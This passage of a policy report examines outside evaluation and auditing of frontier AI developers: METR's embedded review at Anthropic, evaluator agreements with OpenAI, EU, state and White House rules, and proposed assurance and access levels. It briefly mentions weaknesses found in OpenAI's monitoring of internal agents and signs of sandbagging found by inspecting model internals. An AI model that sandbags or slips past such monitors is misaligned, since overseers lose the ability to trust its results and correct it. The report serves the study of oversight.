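*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had raised a broader objection in September. Companies seldom make claims about risk that are precise enough for an auditor to call true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger of losing control of AI. Cotra argued that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. METR had no tested standard to apply, as an auditor in an established field would, so it had to decide what to measure, how to measure it and what the result meant. Other researchers therefore have an unusually strong reason to want to see its evidence.

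Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result, but a company that can drop topics from a review can keep information from readers without redacting anything.

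### Evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic's arrangement is an example of embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months. They can examine models during training, look at how staff use them, and ask decision-makers for their reasons.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Outside evaluators have usually received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, the company's own staff may have been using it for months, and some of the most serious dangers could arise in that period. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model is running. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to do this kind of work. But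 its point about procedures is hard to dispute, since testing a model can't show whether anyone at the company reads the model's logs.

Evaluators working inside a company can find faults, but a short visit may end before they can check the repairs. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

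The main disadvantage is that evaluators need the company's goodwill to get in and to be invited back. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Under this pressure, even an honest evaluator may choose the milder of two accurate sentences, or decide that a disputed point is not worth an argument. METR's criticism of the February Risk Report and its statement about the redactions suggest that it has so far resisted this pressure fairly well.

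AI companies and their evaluators hire from the same small group of experts. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict. Disclosure is the right minimum, but it can't remove the incentive to please the company for an evaluator who hopes for an offer. A rule against joining a company for a year or two after assessing it would reduce that incentive more, though it might make evaluators harder to recruit.

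Companies can negotiate very different terms under the same description. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo is to have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

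Apollo's agreement also lets it publish something an employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a confused or mistaken employee, but could keep a correct warning out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Goodfire's work is further from being an independent check. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. The work may be valuable to OpenAI, but outsiders should give it less weight than an assessment written for them.

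Access also does little to make a study repeatable. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. To make METR's study more repeatable without publishing its own secrets, Anthropic could give the same records to a second team, chosen by someone else, and ask it to estimate the speedup before seeing METR's answer. If the second team also got about two, readers would have much less reason to worry about METR's judgement, while an estimate of 1.2 would show them how much the result depended on who interpreted the data.

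Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted evidence later. Details that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be of little use two years later, when the methods have changed. The company could give METR a hash of the full file now, as IBM could have done with Deep Blue's logs, so that readers could eventually check that the released evidence was the same evidence METR saw. Readers would still have to wait two years to find out whether METR had interpreted it correctly, which is a long time if the pace of research really has doubled.

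## What laws and assurance standards ask of outside evaluators

METR and Anthropic set the terms of their arrangement themselves. Governments have also begun to set terms for outside checks of AI developers, but most of the rules in place at the end of 2026 concern whether a company follows its safety procedures, not whether its claims about its models are true.

| Rule | Status | Outside check | Starts |
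|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | No audit required | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | No audit required | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | Annual audit of compliance | January 2028 for the audit |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | External auditor | Hire by December 31, 2026 |

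### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". As Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice. It must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, a document describing how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. A company that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

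Of the five rules, the Code comes closest to checking capabilities, because it calls for outsiders to test the models themselves. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), signatories should give evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests. They should also provide, where relevant, the model's standing instructions, information about its training data and the results of earlier tests. The tests cover dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, so the Code does not require anyone to check a claim that a model is good at mathematics.

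The Code requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, so companies have a lot of discretion over what access to give. The Code considers four weeks appropriate for most tests, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one week in 2025.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is largely similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that neither law requires an independent audit.

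Illinois added that requirement in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. This second threshold measures computing rather than ability, so it excludes very capable models trained with less computing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it, with about 30 expected by 2027.

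The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's section on safety frameworks and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for this, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the text doesn't mention access to the models.

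The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work. That is an improvement, but a procedure can work as written and still produce a misleading result. Suppose a company commits in its framework to testing each model's hacking ability before release, and it runs the test with a limit of one million tokens per attempt. The auditor can confirm that the test took place and that the right executive approved the release, but the act doesn't require the auditor to find out whether the model would have succeeded with ten million.

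The same section of the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor checking compliance with this clause would have to ask whether a statement like "our model cannot help build a biological weapon" is true, or at least whether the company had good grounds for it. But auditors may leave the clause to the Attorney General, who alone can enforce the act.

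The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The company makes the redactions, but it must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. A company that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The smallest companies the act covers have $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is only 0.2% of that, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

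### The White House Accord and federal testing

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

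The Accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company then agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan lists SpaceX as a signatory instead of xAI.

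A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The commitment also doesn't specify which claims the auditor should check. The government task force that deals with the companies has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it can't compel them to do more. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

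The federal government also tests models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let a government centre, CAISI, evaluate models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Newsday reported that in June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary national-security vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release.

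These tests examine what models can do, and the state laws don't require anyone outside the company to check that. But outsiders can't judge how good the vetting is, because the White House decided to share its framework only with participating companies (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government has good reason to hide the test questions, but it could publish its methods and pass marks without revealing the questions.

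### What an auditor takes on trust

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels rate the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so a thorough auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

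| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
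| 4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has found a completely new way round the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might spend three weeks testing one system and report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff and checks that the tested model is the one customers get. These checks can expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but they would probably miss a secret training run or a long-running cover-up.

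Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice at the time at level 1 and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's work inside Anthropic had some features of level 2, though METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

The higher levels also examine more of the company. An accurate audit of one model can still mislead readers about its developer. For example, the public version of a model may have strong safeguards while staff use a more capable version with fewer restrictions.

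Level 3 isn't yet feasible because the auditor would have to know about every major training run, which requires tracking what all the company's chips are doing. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and an auditor can account for 97% of their time over a year. The remaining 3% is equivalent to 3,000 chips running all year, easily enough to train a capable model in secret. Auditors would also need full access to the models' internals without being able to steal them. Researchers have tried secure hardware for this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

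Level 4 has to work even if the company is determined to cheat. It would require records from all the company's computers that nobody can secretly alter, unannounced inspections, and checks on the chips themselves, including destroying some to look for tampering. The tools are immature, and prototypes such as FlashProve are still far too slow for routine use.

Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They described both dates as uncertain.

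### What access lets an evaluator find out

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, based on what the company gives an evaluator. The assurance levels are separate and describe how much readers can trust the conclusion.

At access level 1, evaluators can prompt the model and read its answers and reasoning traces. They can also switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. This helps them tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. But they can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they will probably find only the more obvious dangers.

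Access level 2 also lets evaluators train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. They also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a dangerous three-token answer. Someone who asks 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.98⁵⁰). If the three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, an evaluator can multiply them to get 2%, even if the answer never appears in testing. This works best for short, direct answers. If the model reasons first, the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to the answer.

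At access level 3, evaluators can inspect and change the calculations inside the model. Researchers have used such methods on models that anyone can download, and found harmful behaviour that they had not found by questioning the models, as well as possible signs of sandbagging. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a company's closed model. Evaluators at this level would also get full internal test reports and transcripts, so they could check whether the company had run its own tests properly.

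Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to the Code's three meanings of "appropriate", which would make level 1 the minimum. This reading is sensible, but they acknowledge that the Code could be read differently. They consider level 2 clearly feasible for companies.

### What developers leave out of their reports

Most outsiders never get special access and have to rely on the report a developer publishes with a model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three such reports with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed of spring 2025.

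Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, or specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Unless a report specifies that result, a reader can't tell whether the company would have called the model safe whatever the test showed.

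The omissions affected how readers could interpret the scores:

- Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that the model beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.
- OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology skills. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers had both models pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had hidden an improvement.
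- Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or just recalling facts.

McCaslin had helped write STREAM, and the scoring required judgement, though the researchers invited the companies to object before finishing. The comparison is also too old to show what reports contained in late 2026. But it shows that companies could fix many of the gaps with little effort, since one report often included what another left out.

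### Secrets, cost and delay

Companies worry that evaluators will leak their secrets. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry ideas between them without meaning to. A dishonest evaluator could also plan an attack using a model without safeguards.

Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own computers and giving evaluators temporary, monitored accounts. They can also require confidentiality agreements or have evaluators read documents on site. Illinois also lets companies restrict note-taking and copying. That protects secrets, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later. A sealed copy of the notes, kept where neither side can change it, would be a better compromise. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the company.

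Cost is a weak objection to audits of the largest developers. Even a $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois act 0.2% of its annual revenue. The act's maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million.

Delay is more of a problem, because a company that keeps improving its model for twenty business days, or four weeks, may release a different model from the one the evaluators tested. Starting with an early version and rerunning the most important tests on the final one would shorten the wait. Deeper access can also save time, because evaluators who can see token probabilities need fewer runs to get a precise estimate.

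### Who qualifies and who pays

There may not be enough qualified auditors. Many people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them or own shares in those companies, and six companies are looking for an auditor by the same date under the Accord. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models, but the bill doesn't set up a body to license auditors.

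Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities. An accounting firm could lead an audit and hire specialists in biology or computer security for parts of it. The programme would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let its recent employees do narrow technical work if they disclose their interests. This would enlarge the pool of auditors without letting someone with a conflict of interest control the audit's conclusion.

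Companies usually pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to keep them happy. Illinois forbids linking the fee to the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. But an auditor who wants next year's contract can still feel pressure. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Specialist AI auditors would struggle to stay within those limits, because a firm that audited only the six Accord signatories, for equal fees, would get nearly 17% of its fees from each.

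A better solution is for someone other than the company to choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source at assurance level 3, and want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its law. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself, though it would then need staff who can choose good ones.

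Auditors also need oversight. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could inspect audits and withdraw auditors' accreditation. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but this proposal would also make their own work easier to criticise.

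### Audits that become box-ticking

An audit can be reduced to checking that documents exist. This risk is greatest when a company writes the rules it will be judged by. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment from any of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could do much better by adopting commitments that others have already made.

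Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. A company can't break a promise that it may consider pausing, and an auditor would have to report that it had complied. Fines for breaking a framework can make this worse by encouraging companies to promise less. Illinois limits the problem by listing ten subjects that every framework must cover and requiring companies to justify material changes publicly, but it doesn't set the standard companies must meet on each subject.

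Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and change the scope of an audit as problems emerge. Auditors would also decide in advance what counts as a pass, and would assume the worst if a company refused access without a good reason.

The most direct remedy would be to require auditors to rerun some of the company's tests, as they would at assurance level 2. If a company published 40 test results and five were wrong, an auditor who reran ten at random would have about a 78% chance of picking at least one of the five. The company would have to keep the tested models available, and the auditor would have to keep its selection secret until the company had published its results.
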